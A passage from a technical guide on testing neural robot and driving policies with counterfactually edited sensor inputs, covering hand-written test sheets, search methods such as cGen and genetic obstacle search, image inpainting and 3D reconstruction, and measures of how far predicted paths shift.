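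Edited images can help people understand a policy without improving their decisions about it. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to play Pacman with different rewards, so that one chased blue ghosts, one sought power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants could score up to three points for identifying which objects mattered most to each agent. The 30 people who saw only ordinary game images averaged 0.8. Another 28 also saw edited images from an older method and averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw edited images from the team's own method averaged 1.65.

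Participants then chose which agent should play for them, to score more points or to survive longer. The edited images made no significant difference to these choices. The team suggests that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game, since people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, while an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts. Similarly, a robot tester may know that a policy responds to barriers without knowing whether it responds early enough for a particular site.

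The edited images did not make people more satisfied with the explanations either, and some people complained of visual artefacts. For the Pacman agents, the team's images produced the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases, so some examples may have been misleading. Exclusions may also have biased the comparison between groups. Each group began with 30 people, but those shown edited images could be excluded for never looking at them. The 23 who remained may have been more careful than the 30 in the control group.

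Writing expectations also takes a lot of expert time. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) considers an autonomous car that has hit a pedestrian. A specialist would ask what the car would have done if it had been driving more slowly, if the pedestrian had been visible earlier or if the road had been dry. The thesis describes this as a heavy burden. To reduce it, the specialist separates the variables that define the event, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, from background conditions such as a puddle or a parked truck. Software then varies the background conditions automatically. For the barrier scene, the operator could fix the positions of the robot and the barrier once and let software vary the lighting, the floor marking and the barrier's colour. Someone still has to decide which variables belong in the background, and a mistake in that choice affects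 every later edit.

None of these studies measured whether testers favour edits they expect the model to pass, but there are reasons to expect it. The tester may have driven the demonstrations, and will then think of the obstacles they drove around. A failed edit also means more work, such as recording new demonstrations. Liang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a short list of edits leaves things out. They compared nine hand-defined relations from earlier research with 46 kinds of edit that their own method produced from traffic rules. The broader set led to more violations for all six models in both countries. One network's violation rate on German footage was 25.71% with the broader set and 11.43% with the hand-defined set. Part of the difference may come from extreme edits such as dust storms, which are not necessarily better tests.

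Software can search for revealing edits, but simple precautions help when a person chooses them. Someone who did not record the demonstrations can pick some of the edits. The tester can mark the edits the model is likely to fail, and add some if there are none. Every edit the tester runs should stay on the sheet, including those with inconvenient results.

### An example test sheet

The invented sheet below uses the barrier scene and a second recording of the same passage when it was open. "No change" means that the last predicted position moves by at most 0.1 metres, the noise floor from the earlier example. The last column gives the reason for each expectation so someone else can challenge it before the run.

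| Edit | Expected response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the barrier, leave the yellow floor marking | Last position at least 2 m further forward, path inside the passage | The passage is clear |
| Erase the marking, leave the barrier | No change | The marking has no meaning for the robot |
| Cut a gap in the barrier, narrower than the robot | Path does not enter the gap | Robot's width |
| Repaint the barrier from green to grey | No change | Colour does not affect whether it blocks |
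| Replace the barrier with a fallen pipe across the passage | Path does not cross the pipe | The robot cannot drive over it |
| Draw a second barrier close behind the robot | Path crosses neither barrier | Site safety rule |
| Draw a toolbox in a side bay | No change | It is out of the robot's way |
| Open passage: draw a barrier 2 m ahead | Path ends before the barrier | The passage is blocked |
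| Open passage: draw the barrier at 4, 3, 2 and 1 m | Progress never rises by more than 0.1 m from one step to the next | A nearer barrier leaves less room |
| Open passage: slide a box from the wall towards the centre in 0.2 m steps | Path always keeps 0.3 m from the box | Site clearance rule |

Several expectations rule out dangerous paths without specifying one correct path. With the box, the robot may pass on either side or turn back, as long as it keeps its distance. The operator never drove in a scene with barriers in front and behind, so the demonstrations don't show a correct response to one. A U-turn that was right in the original image would now take the robot into the second barrier, and the site rule is the tester's only basis for counting it as a failure.

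## Letting a search find the revealing edits

Every edit on that sheet comes from a person who already suspects something about the model. A search program starts from the output instead, as in the loan example from Wachter and colleagues. The operator names an action, such as reversing, and the program looks for the smallest plausible change to the scene that produces it. The operator then judges whether that change is a good reason for the action, as a box in front of the robot would be for reversing and a box behind it would not.

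This search is harder with a robot's inputs than with a loan application, which contains a few numbers that each mean something. The inspection robot's image has 10,000 pixels, and most ways of changing them produce an image that couldn't match any scene. Much of the complexity of the methods below comes from keeping the edits plausible.

### A network that redraws the image

Smith and Ramamoorthy built the first of these methods, cGen, in their companion paper on the inspection robot. It uses three networks. A generator takes the recorded image x and outputs an edited image x′. A classifier tries to tell real recordings from the generator's images. The last network is the controller under test, whose parameters stay fixed because the aim is to find edits and not to improve the controller. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier, and the generator learns to minimise

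L = α L_g(x, x′) + β L_c(x′) + γ L_p(x′, t)

L_g is the distance between the original and the edited image. L_c is large when the classifier recognises the edited image as generated. L_p is the distance between the controller's output on the edited image and the target output t, which the operator chooses.

Raising α makes the edits smaller, and if the other weights were zero, the generator would return the original image. Raising β makes the edited images more like the training data. Raising γ brings the controller's output closer to the target, but with γ alone the generator could return meaningless noise that had the right effect. Smith and Ramamoorthy used weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for their first robot task. With these weights, enlarging an edit by one unit lowers the total loss only if it cuts the prediction error by more than eight units, assuming realism stays the same. The terms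 measure different things, so the weights don't mean that keeping edits small mattered eight times as much as reaching the target.

In that task, the arm of a real PR2 robot had to reach a red cube by moving from object to object. It could move only to an object within a set distance, so a wide gap stopped it. In one scene where the arm was stuck, cGen drew a green cube in the gap, and in another it drew two extra objects. Smith and Ramamoorthy report that the arm reached its target once the scene matched the edit. They don't say how many scenes they tried.

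cGen uses gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The arm's controller was conventional image-processing code that doesn't provide gradients, so Smith and Ramamoorthy trained a network to imitate it and searched for edits that worked on the imitation. The runs on the robot were a necessary check, since an error in the imitation could have let an edit succeed there but fail on the real controller.

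For the simulated Husky, the target was a straight line of future positions, and the generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and redraws the image from that list. Smith and Ramamoorthy trained the network to reproduce recorded images, then kept it fixed while the search adjusted only the list. The edited images look more like the training images, but the search has to start again for every image and target, whereas the PR2 version produces an edit in a single run of the generator.

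In one scene, a green barrier closed the passage, and the search replaced it with two barriers and a gap between them. The predicted path moved closer to the target line without matching it. Smith and Ramamoorthy explain that the classifier penalised scenes with a barrier only on the right, because no demonstration included one. But a half-width barrier is easy to build on a rig. The classifier can penalise a scene that is possible but unfamiliar, and a search that avoids unfamiliar scenes will miss the faults that appear only in them.

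In other scenes the search added or removed obstacles, and sometimes rotated the whole scene. The image is centred on the robot, so a rotation presumably corresponds to turning the robot rather than moving anything on the platform.

### Edit size as a measure of robustness

Smith and Ramamoorthy also used cGen to compare controllers. Control engineers describe a system's robustness by its margins, which measure how large a disturbance it can take before it stops working properly. Calculating these margins usually requires a mathematical model of the system, which a neural network trained on demonstrations doesn't provide. Smith and Ramamoorthy meant the size of the edit to substitute for the margins.

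They trained three controllers for the same inspection rounds. The first learned from demonstrations with cones and barriers, the second from demonstrations with cones only, and the third from demonstrations without obstacles. As a baseline, they added random noise to the images and increased it until the prediction changed by more than a fixed amount. All three controllers tolerated about the same amount of noise, so this test could not distinguish a controller that had learned about obstacles from one that hadn't.

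The edits separated the three controllers. Smith and Ramamoorthy ran cGen on 10 scenes with target directions up to 45 degrees either side of straight ahead. The first controller needed small edits, and its predictions came close to the targets. The cones-only controller came about as close but needed larger edits, and it did worse than the first in both scenes with a green barrier. In those scenes, cGen had to change or remove the barrier and add cones to guide the controller. The third controller needed large edits and still missed its targets. It matched the others only in the obstacle-free scene. The losses appear only in charts. There was also only one trained controller of each kind, so some of the difference could come from chance in training, though the pattern fits what each controller was trained on.

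It is less clear whether a small edit indicates a robust controller. In this experiment, Smith and Ramamoorthy count a controller as more robust when a smaller edit is enough to get it working again. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) describe the same work the opposite way, writing that a controller is probably robust if only a very different image changes its output much.

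A small edit is a good sign if the robot is stuck and the target is a clear run, because moving one cone would free it, but a bad sign if the robot is driving safely and the target is a collision. The experiment with three controllers measured recovery, so the first reading applies. Under the second, the controller that had never seen an obstacle would look the most robust, because its output hardly responds to obstacles. An edit size therefore can't be interpreted unless the tester also states the target and how close the output came to it.

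The distance between two images is also a poor measure of how much has changed on the rig. Repainting a long barrier changes far more pixels than placing a small cone in the robot's path, but only the cone should affect the route.

Smith and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Attainment Regions in Feature-Parameter Space for High-Level Debugging in Autonomous Robots*, avoided this problem by searching over physical quantities. They simulated more than 400 trials of a Husky driving up a ramp, varying the slope from 0 to 30 degrees, the presence of synthetic ice and the settings of the wheel controller. They then fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate the chance of success for untried combinations. For an icy ramp at about 22 degrees, the model predicted failure, and the search returned a slope of 8 degrees, which raised the estimated chance of success to 80%. A site engineer can act on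 a 14-degree change in slope. The estimate also covers the whole climb, not just the robot's next action, but it required hundreds of simulated runs.

With the slope held fixed, the search changed the ice value instead, stopping at 0.53 on a scale from 0 (no ice) to 1 (ice). Smith and Ramamoorthy read this as "no ice", although 0.53 is slightly closer to 1 and no ramp in the experiment was half icy. They tested one of the system's proposals, a change to the controller settings, on the real Husky, and all three trials succeeded. They report no trial of the lowered ramp.

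### Searching for boxes in a laser scan

Remman and Lekkas searched for edits to laser scans and reproduced two of the edits with cardboard boxes. They used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. Its scanner measures the distance to the nearest object in 180 directions, two degrees apart. The policy receives these readings along with the direction and distance of its goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate, each between −1 and 1 before scaling. It learned by trial and error in randomly generated simulated rooms, without human demonstrations.

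Remman and Lekkas first tried DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a general-purpose tool that searches for changed inputs. In the test scene, simulated walls stood on both sides of the robot and the goal was straight ahead. The policy drove forward at 0.964. When they asked for a change that would make it reverse, DiCE returned scattered readings that looked like noise, and adjusting its settings to keep the scan closer to the original didn't help. Neighbouring beams usually hit the same object, so their readings should change together, but DiCE doesn't account for this. The comparison isn't entirely fair, as they acknowledge. They had to modify DiCE to handle two outputs, didn't try its other search options, and judged realism by eye.

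Their own method searches over objects and calculates the readings from them. Each virtual obstacle is a circle or a rectangle described by six numbers, which give its type, position, orientation and size. Ray casting then draws a line from the sensor in each of the 180 directions and records the distance at which it first meets a virtual obstacle. If b_i is the recorded reading in direction i and c_i is the virtual one, the edited reading is

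d_i = min(b_i, c_i)

If a wall is 3 metres away and the search puts a box 1 metre away in the same direction, the edited reading is 1 metre. If it puts the box 4 metres away, behind the wall, the reading stays at 3 metres. The edited scan is roughly what the robot would record if those obstacles were in the room, and the method needs no classifier to judge realism.

The rule can only shorten readings, so the search can add obstacles but can't remove any. Remman and Lekkas also describe a rule that uses the virtual reading wherever a beam meets a virtual obstacle, even one behind a real wall, but they used the minimum in all three of their cases.

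A genetic algorithm chooses the obstacles. It starts with 100 random layouts, runs the policy on each edited scan and scores the results. It then combines the better layouts, changes some of their numbers at random and repeats this for up to 100 generations, or about 10,000 policy runs at most. With five obstacles, the search sets 30 numbers instead of 180. Unlike cGen, it needs only the policy's outputs, so it also works on controllers without gradients.

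The operator gives a range for each output, because asking for an exact speed would make the search needlessly hard. A layout loses more points the further the policy's outputs fall outside these ranges. It can also lose points for moving the readings away from the original scan. The search rejects any layout with an obstacle too close to the sensor. In the first two cases, Remman and Lekkas set the weight on closeness to the original scan to zero, so nothing in the score kept the edits small. Those results show that a certain kind of change is enough to produce the action, but not that it is the smallest change that would do so.

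### What the three searches found

The first case began with a real scan from an open space with the goal straight ahead. Remman and Lekkas searched for a layout that would make the robot reverse without turning much. The search took 205.51 seconds, and each of the four layouts they show has an obstacle directly in front of the robot. They then put a cardboard box in a similar position and started the robot. It began by reversing, as predicted, but its turning commands were erratic, which they attribute to differences between the training simulator and the real room.

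In the second case, they tried to make the robot crash. A large box stood in front of it, and the policy made it reverse to the left. The search took 39.84 seconds to find layouts that would make the robot drive forward at 0.6 or more of full speed. The layout they chose had more obstacles in front of the robot, which seems counterintuitive. They placed a small box slightly to the right of the large one, and the robot moved forward at first. It then edged forwards and backwards, turned right and drove round both boxes.

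The single-scan prediction was right about the start of the run but wrong about the crash, because the policy received a new scan each time the robot moved. The odd first action still deserves attention, since a person writing a test sheet probably wouldn't think of adding a second box to make the robot advance. But the way the question was set up made an odd answer likely. The minimum rule doesn't allow the obvious edit, which is to remove the large box. The request also accepted any turning rate, so curving forward around the boxes would have satisfied it as well as driving straight into them.

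The third case examined the policy's tendency to turn left. In a simulated scan with a box 2.5 metres ahead, the policy drove forward and turned sharply left. Remman and Lekkas let the search add one obstacle and set a forward right turn as the target, this time with a small weight on closeness. All 100 edits they generated put the obstacle on the left. The result was the same when they set the closeness weight to zero. They conclude that the policy turns left by default here and turns right only when something is in the way.

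That conclusion is well supported for this scene, because the search could have put the obstacle anywhere. But the 100 edits shouldn't count as 100 separate tests, because they all come from one scan and one search method. They also don't explain where the habit came from or show whether it appears in other scenes. To help check other scenes without a search, the tester could mirror recorded scans and goal positions from left to right. A policy without a preferred side should mirror its turns.

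### Searches on driving scenes

Better image generators made it practical to search for edits to single objects in camera images. *OCTET* (2023), by Zemni, Chen and colleagues, uses a generator that draws a street scene from 40 "blobs", each with its own position, shape and appearance. The search penalises every change to a blob, so it tends to alter a few objects and leave the rest alone. The operator can also restrict it to one object.

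They applied the search to a model that gives yes-or-no answers on whether a car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the model did not answer "stop". Restricting the search to that car showed that the model would answer "stop" if the car were closer and its lights clearer. Restricting it to the other cars showed that brake lights on a different vehicle would also produce "stop". The team did not expect this and suggests investigating it further.

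They also tested whether such edits help people find a fault. They trained a model so that cars on the left could affect its decision about turning right, then showed 20 people images, the model's decisions and edited versions of the images. Another 20 saw the same material without the edits. On new images, the first group predicted the model's decision 70% of the time and the second 52.5%. When asked to describe the model, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did. About a third of the first group missed the fault, so someone still has to study what the search returns. The 65% may be too high, because any answer containing the word "left" counted.

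Later work applies the idea to the motion of other road users. *CounterScene* (2026) makes a small change to one vehicle's motion in a recorded traffic scene so that a collision follows. In one example, it shortens the safety gap kept by a following car, which causes a rear-end crash. The paper compares this with methods that add unstructured noise to a vehicle's path and often just make it wander off course. Some drivers behave so badly that no policy could avoid a collision, so the tester has to check that a safe response was available before blaming the tested policy.

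### When a search is better than a list

The main advantage of a search is that it tries far more scenes than a person would, without first ruling out those that seem uninteresting. A tester would probably not have thought to include the brake lights on the wrong car or the second box that made the robot advance.

Covering many recordings doesn't require a search, though. *SparseWAM* (2026) gives an image-editing model fixed instructions, such as removing the vehicle in front and filling the space with road. Simple rules select suitable recordings, so the removal is applied only to scenes with a vehicle 5 to 30 metres ahead in the car's own lane. This produced 400 pairs of images in each of four categories, and only 1.82% of the initial edits had to be rejected. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* also automates the choice of edit. A vision-language model proposes at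 most one edit per scene from a closed list, and the pipeline skips scenes where none applies. Both approaches can reveal only the kinds of fault that their predefined edits test for.

A search has the opposite weakness, because it accepts any edit that produces the target output. When Smith and Ramamoorthy tested cGen on photographs of faces and asked for sunglasses, several results had noise around the eyes instead, which the classifier accepted as sunglasses. Restricting the search to boxes and cylinders rules out this sort of noise, but the search can still return a layout that produces the target output only because of a quirk in the policy. In *White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots*, Rano and Christensen deliberately look for such weaknesses, using two methods to find attacks on a robot's obstacle avoidance.

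A tester can separate a quirk from a general fault by varying the edit that the search found. Suppose a box at 1.40 metres makes the robot drive forward when it should stop. The tester can move the box in steps of 5 centimetres in every direction and run the policy again at each position. If the robot drives forward for every position within half a metre, it is likely to meet such a box at work. If it does so only at exactly 1.40 metres, the fault is real, but the robot will seldom encounter it unless someone places a box there deliberately to trigger it.

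This is also why the tester shouldn't treat search results as a failure rate. A search that scores 10,000 layouts and returns the worst one shows that a bad layout exists, but not how common such layouts are. Zemni and colleagues could reverse almost any decision if they allowed large enough edits. A sensible model will also change its answer when a road becomes blocked, so the number of successful searches is uninformative, and the tester has to look at what changed.

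The action is already fixed, so before a search the tester should write down which reasons would justify it. For example, obstacles that are only behind the robot would not justify reversing, and Remman and Lekkas say that reversing because of them could indicate irrational behaviour.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. If the program finds no layout that makes the robot drive into a barrier, the policy may be sound, or the program may be unable to produce the dangerous layout. That layout might require a shape the program can't draw, more obstacles than it is allowed to place, or the removal of an object. A tester can check the program by running it on a policy with a planted fault, like the one Zemni and colleagues trained. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find faults in the original policy is no evidence that the original policy is safe.

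## Making an edited input the sensor could have produced

Once a person or a search program has chosen an edit, it has to be rendered as sensor data. Ray casting works well enough for laser scans because each reading is only a distance. Camera images are harder to edit because they also record light. A barrier hides part of the floor, casts a shadow and may be reflected in a wet patch, so erasing only the barrier leaves an image that no camera could have taken.

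The model may then react to the flaw in the edit. Suppose the operator erases the barrier but leaves its shadow, and the model still predicts a U-turn. The tester may conclude that the model never used the barrier, when the shadow was enough to reveal it. Or suppose the operator moves a toolbox in a side bay and leaves a smear where it stood. If the predicted path swerves, the tester may conclude that irrelevant objects distract the model, when it was reacting to the smear.

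### Painting and filling

The easiest method is to paint over an object or paste in one cut from another picture. From overhead, an obstacle looks roughly the same size anywhere in the image, which is partly why hand-painting worked for the inspection robot. In a forward view, an object twice as far away should look half as tall, nearer objects should cover part of it, and the light on it should come from the same direction as in the rest of the scene. A pasted object often fails to meet some of these conditions, and it usually has a hard outline and no shadow.

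To remove an object, software can fill the hole from its surroundings. A well-known 2004 method by Criminisi and colleagues copies small patches from the intact part of the image into the hole. It starts where a strong edge, such as the line between floor and wall, meets the hole, so that the edge continues across. This suits a plain floor, but the method can only reuse what appears elsewhere in the picture, so it can't restore a doorway that the barrier hid.

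The result also depends on the mask, the outline of the region to fill. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from recorded street scenes to test six driving policies. They widened each pedestrian's outline by 9 pixels and filled it with a neural inpainting network. A long shadow on the road would still lie outside that mask. Extending the mask doesn't always solve this, because a mask that also covers reflections may hide details needed to rebuild the background (*ObjectDrop*, 2024).

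### Generators that also remove shadows

Diffusion models produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They can generate a new background instead of copying one, but they may also add an object. In a comparison in *ObjectDrop*, an ordinary inpainting model replaced the object it was meant to remove with a different one. In a robot test, this could be worse than a smear, because if a crate replaces the barrier, the picture looks natural and a U-turn is still correct.

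Newer tools try to remove an object's effects on the scene too. *EffectLearner* (2026) gives a list of effects to look for, which a tester could use as a checklist:

- shadows
- reflections in water, metal and glossy floors
- light that the object gives off or blocks
- distortion or tint seen through transparent material
- duplicates in mirrors and glass
- physical traces such as ripples, smoke and dust

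ObjectClear, the tool described in *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025), removes an object's shadow and reflection when given a mask of the object alone. Where several shadows overlap, it may leave the target's shadow or erase a neighbour's. *DORS* (2026), a tool for crowded scenes, can also leave a shadow or reflection behind. After *GeoRemover* (2025) removed a cup from a reflective table, some of the cup's colour remained in nearby reflections, and when a mask covered only part of a bottle, the tool drew an extra bottle. These examples were picked to illustrate limits, so they don't show how often the tools fail, but they suggest that edits to images of a wet steel deck need closer inspection than edits to images of a dry concrete floor.

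Speed also matters if a search has to generate thousands of edits. *OSOR* (2026) removes objects and their shadows in a single step and runs 10.6 times faster than ObjectClear.

Some editors work from a written instruction without a mask. The instructions in *SparseWAM* name the change and ask the editor to keep everything else as it was, but the editor may still leave part of an object it was told to remove, or alter another vehicle or the road layout. An instruction to add a pedestrian in front of the car also doesn't specify the distance. A pedestrian at 5 metres calls for a different response from one at 30 metres, so the tester has to work out where the new pedestrian stands before judging the policy's response.

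### Editing a reconstructed scene

All these methods redraw one picture at a time. The alternative is to reconstruct the scene in 3D, edit the reconstruction, and render new images from it. Gaussian splatting, now a common way to do this, represents a scene as a very large number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until images rendered from them match the recorded ones. A tester can then delete or move the blobs that make up the barrier. *SceneForge* (2026) similarly removes objects from a shared 3D scene, so all the camera views are automatically consistent.

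The reconstruction contains only what the cameras saw, so deleting a barrier can leave a hole in the floor or wall behind it. *NEO* (2026) notes that an earlier robot tool filled such holes by interpolation and had limited ability to recover hidden shapes. To avoid such holes, *φ-RIE* (2026) completes the background as it turns the objects in a captured scene into separate, movable ones. Deleting a barrier also usually leaves its shadow behind, because the shadow is part of the floor blobs' colours.

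Moving an object exposes sides that no camera recorded. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can affect a test. They reconstructed nine street scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and removed all moving traffic except one vehicle. That vehicle cut in front of the test car, approached it head-on, or stood still facing it. They ran each motion in each scene with two combinations of distance and speed, for a total of 54 closed-loop runs of 16 seconds each. The same planner drove in every run, using images rendered for three forward-facing cameras.

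When the images showed the vehicle as reconstructed from the recording, with missing or distorted surfaces, the planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs (22.2%). When the team replaced this vehicle with a complete one generated from a single recorded image, and added a flat black blob underneath as a shadow, the planner avoided a collision in 34 runs (63.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 25.9 to 55.6 percentage points. Both versions used the same boxes to detect collisions, so the difference comes from how the planner responded to the images.

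The experiment shows that a tester using the damaged vehicle could have blamed the planner for many collisions that the rendering helped to cause. It doesn't establish that 63.0% is the right figure, because Zhao and colleagues did not stage these encounters on a road. The choice of generator mattered much less. The planner avoided a collision in 34 runs with the team's own generator and in 33 with a general-purpose one that the team had not adapted to vehicles.

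A tester can measure the quality of a reconstruction before editing it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, filmed indoor scenes with a phone for one to three minutes and set aside 12.5% of the usable frames. They rebuilt each scene from the rest, rendered it from the camera positions of the frames they had set aside, and compared each rendered image with the real one. One of their measures uses DINOv2, an image encoder that some VLA policies contain. The score is 1 when the encoder's outputs for the two images point in the same direction. Over eight scenes, three reconstruction methods averaged 0.502, 0.587 and 0.697 on this measure.

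Even the best method left a large gap. Blank and reflective surfaces, such as walls and glossy tabletops, are particularly hard to reconstruct. In trials with three VLA policies on eight tasks, Wang and colleagues found that simulated performance matched real performance more closely when the reconstructions were better. But the unused frames show only the original scene, so they can't be used to check whether the software has correctly filled the hole behind a deleted barrier.

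### Inputs that an edit can miss

An edit can look perfect and still fail if another of the policy's inputs reveals the object. The driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* use images from three or four cameras at several moments in time, so an object removed from only the latest frame would seem to vanish suddenly. The team therefore used software to outline the object in each camera's view and follow it from frame to frame, and people corrected the outlines, called masks. Removing 157 objects for one of the models took 1,332 masks, more than eight per object.

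Yang and colleagues edited only the front camera's images, and for policies with several cameras they kept only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian. This is simple and safe, but it leaves out pedestrians near the edge of the front view. *SceneCrafter* (2025) jointly edits several camera views of a driving scene to add or remove objects.

Depth readings need the same change as the picture. One of the six policies also uses a laser scanner, so Yang and colleagues deleted the laser points inside the pedestrian's box. That removes the person but leaves a gap where a real beam would have continued and probably hit the road or a wall. To calculate the missing readings, the tester has to know what was behind the pedestrian.

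Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, handle depth more carefully. Their system edits images so that a robot arm can plan for where a moving object will be. It erases the object from its present position, fills in the colours from the surrounding image, and takes the depth from a stored view of the empty scene if one is available. It then redraws the object at the predicted position, works out which parts of it the robot or other objects would hide, and makes the matching change in the wrist-camera images.

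The robot's own motion can also give the object away, as with the car whose speed history still shows it braking for an erased pedestrian. A robot arm has a similar problem, since an arm halfway to a cup shows where the cup was. Park and colleagues measured this by moving the target and checking whether the predicted grasp moved with it. If the target moves a distance λ in direction u, and the predicted grasp position changes from q to q′, the gain is

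G = u · (q′ − q) / λ

A gain of 1 means the grasp follows the target exactly, and a gain of 0 means it doesn't follow at all. For one model, the average gain was 0.885 at the start of a grasping task and 0.063 after the robot had taken 48 actions. If the target moved 10 centimetres, the predicted grasp would have moved about 9 centimetres at the start but less than 1 centimetre later. The model kept no memory of earlier frames, so the difference had to come from the robot's current state. The arm's pose appears in both the joint readings and the images, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

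A tester can reduce the problem by editing a frame recorded before the robot began to react. In the barrier example, this is a frame in which the robot is still driving straight ahead at its usual speed. If no such frame exists, a small response to the edit is weak evidence that the model overlooks obstacles.

Changing the recorded speed is another option, though it can create a new mismatch. In many of Yang and colleagues' recordings the car was standing still, so staying still was correct with or without the pedestrian. They ran the policies again with the input speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second. The number of cases in which the car would have come within a metre of the pedestrian if the policy had not seen them rose from 53 to 787, counting every combination of policy, scene and speed. But some of the policies also receive earlier frames, and no real car could have produced frames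 recorded at a standstill together with a speed input of 8 metres per second. *TerrainForge* (2026) avoids this kind of mismatch when it edits the shape of a road by applying the same change to the scene, the vehicle's dynamics and the motion of the camera.

### Controls on the quality of edits

Null edits, which inpaint a patch without removing an object, measure how much the editing tool itself changes the policy's output. When Yang and colleagues pasted inpainted patches onto empty road, the planned path moved 5% to 17% as far as it did when they removed a pedestrian. If removing a pedestrian shifts the path by 1 metre, the patch alone might account for 5 to 17 centimetres. *What Do They See?* attributes changes in output after photorealistic inpainting to the removed object, not to artefacts. Judging by Yang and colleagues' figures, this is mostly right for their tool, but the effect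 of artefacts is too large to ignore when responses are small.

Empty road is also one of the easiest backgrounds to fill, and an empty patch has no shadow that the edit could miss. A stricter null edit would fill an area of the same size next to the real object, against a similar background. For a reconstructed scene, the null edit is a rendering with nothing changed. The tester should compare the edited rendering with this unchanged one, not with the original photograph. Otherwise, the measured response to the edit will include the effects of any differences between the renderer and the camera.

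Some edits fail, and the tester has to find and discard them. Yang and colleagues ran a separate object detector on their images. It found the pedestrian in all of the originals and still found one in 8.5% of the images after removal. They also compared the effect of removing the pedestrian with that of darkening the image to resemble night. Across the six policies, removal moved the path 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening did, and 0.30 to 0.64 times as far when they counted only edits that the detector had verified. Incomplete removals probably hid part of the policies' response, although the verified frames may have differed in other ways.

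People can catch faults that a detector misses. In *SparseWAM*, two annotators checked every edited image to see that the edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint had not changed, and that there were no noticeable artefacts. The raters who helped choose a removal tool for *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* first judged the edited frame without seeing the original. Someone who has seen the original knows where the removed object stood and will look for faults there. The team also discarded edits that left a clue to the object, such as the red glare of tail lights after the car was removed.

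A tester who asks people to rate whether edited recordings look real could mix in some untouched ones, since raters who call a third of those fake will also reject good edits. A high rating doesn't guarantee that an edit is harmless, because a network may respond to pixel patterns that people don't notice.

The tester should discard failed edits before looking at the policy's output. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to find an artefact in every image on which the policy did badly. It also helps to record which conditions the discarded edits showed. If most of them showed wet floors, the remaining edits provide little evidence of how the policy behaves on wet floors.

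### Comparing edits with the real scene

The most direct control is to make some of the edits physically. The tester records the passage with the barrier and erases it from the image, then someone takes the real barrier away and the robot records the passage again from the same place. If x is the original image, xₑ the edited one and xᵣ the new recording, then

f(xₑ) − f(x) = [f(xᵣ) − f(x)] + [f(xₑ) − f(xᵣ)]

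The first bracket is the model's response to the real change, and the second is the error that the edit added. Suppose the predicted end point moves forward by 4.0 metres after the edit and by 3.7 metres after the real removal. The edit added 0.3 metres of error, which is above the 0.1-metre noise floor of the earlier example but much smaller than the 3.7-metre response. If the two brackets were about the same size, the tester couldn't rely on that kind of edit.

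Re-staging a scene also introduces errors, because the light changes and the robot never stops in exactly the same place. To measure these errors, the tester can record the unchanged scene twice, with the same delay as between the original and re-staged recordings. A few re-staged examples of each kind of edit would be enough to reveal an editing tool that regularly misleads the model, but they could miss one that fails only occasionally.

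Published comparisons of this sort are hard to find. Remman and Lekkas put real boxes where their search had placed virtual ones, but they watched how the robot drove and did not compare the policy's outputs on matched scans. Yang and colleagues plan to record real scenes with and without a pedestrian next. Testers could adapt the design in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which sets up nine tabletop tasks both in simulation and on a real robot and makes the same kinds of change in both, such as changes to the lighting, layout and objects.

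Edited images are easy to check in a simulator, because it can render the changed scene exactly. Park and colleagues tested their edits this way on 300 scenes in which a two-armed robot had to grasp a moving roller. They gave the system the roller's true velocity, so that errors in predicting its motion would not affect the result. Using one model, the robot succeeded in 92.33% of scenes with edited images and 94.00% with rendered images. Using another, it succeeded in 90.00% and 93.67%, respectively.

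Those gains amount to 5 and 11 extra successes out of 300. Chance could easily explain the 5, and the 11 is not conclusive either. Replacing the system's velocity estimate with the true velocity had added more, 9.00 and 11.33 percentage points. So for this task, fairly basic edits were nearly as good as perfect images.

The conditions favoured the edits because the system had depth readings and a stored view of the empty scene, and the simulation did not test it against real glare or dirt on the lens. Measuring success also misses small errors, since a gripper can be slightly off and still hold the roller. An edited-input check measures the shift in the predicted action, so an error too small to spoil a grasp could still exceed the noise floor.

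## Measuring how far the predicted action moves

A tester can judge the predicted paths by eye when only one barrier has been erased, as in the 2020 check. With hundreds of edits, the tester needs a numerical measure of how far each path moves and a way to tell whether a shift of half a metre is meaningful.

### Average and final displacement

Suppose the model predicts positions p₁, p₂, …, p_T from the original image and p′₁, p′₂, …, p′_T from the edited one. The average displacement is the mean straight-line distance between matching positions, and the final displacement is the distance between the last two:

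average = (1/T) Σ ‖p′ₜ − pₜ‖

final = ‖p′_T − p_T‖

These formulas are standard error measures in traffic prediction. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, defines them as distances between a vehicle's predicted path and its actual path. In an edited-input check, both paths come from the model, so the distance measures how much the edit changed the prediction, not how accurate either prediction was.

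In an invented example, a robot starts at (0, 0) facing along a passage, where the first coordinate is metres forward and the second is metres to the left. The model predicts a U-turn when the image shows a barrier, and predicts that the robot will drive on when the barrier is erased.

| Step | Barrier in image | Barrier erased | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.10 |
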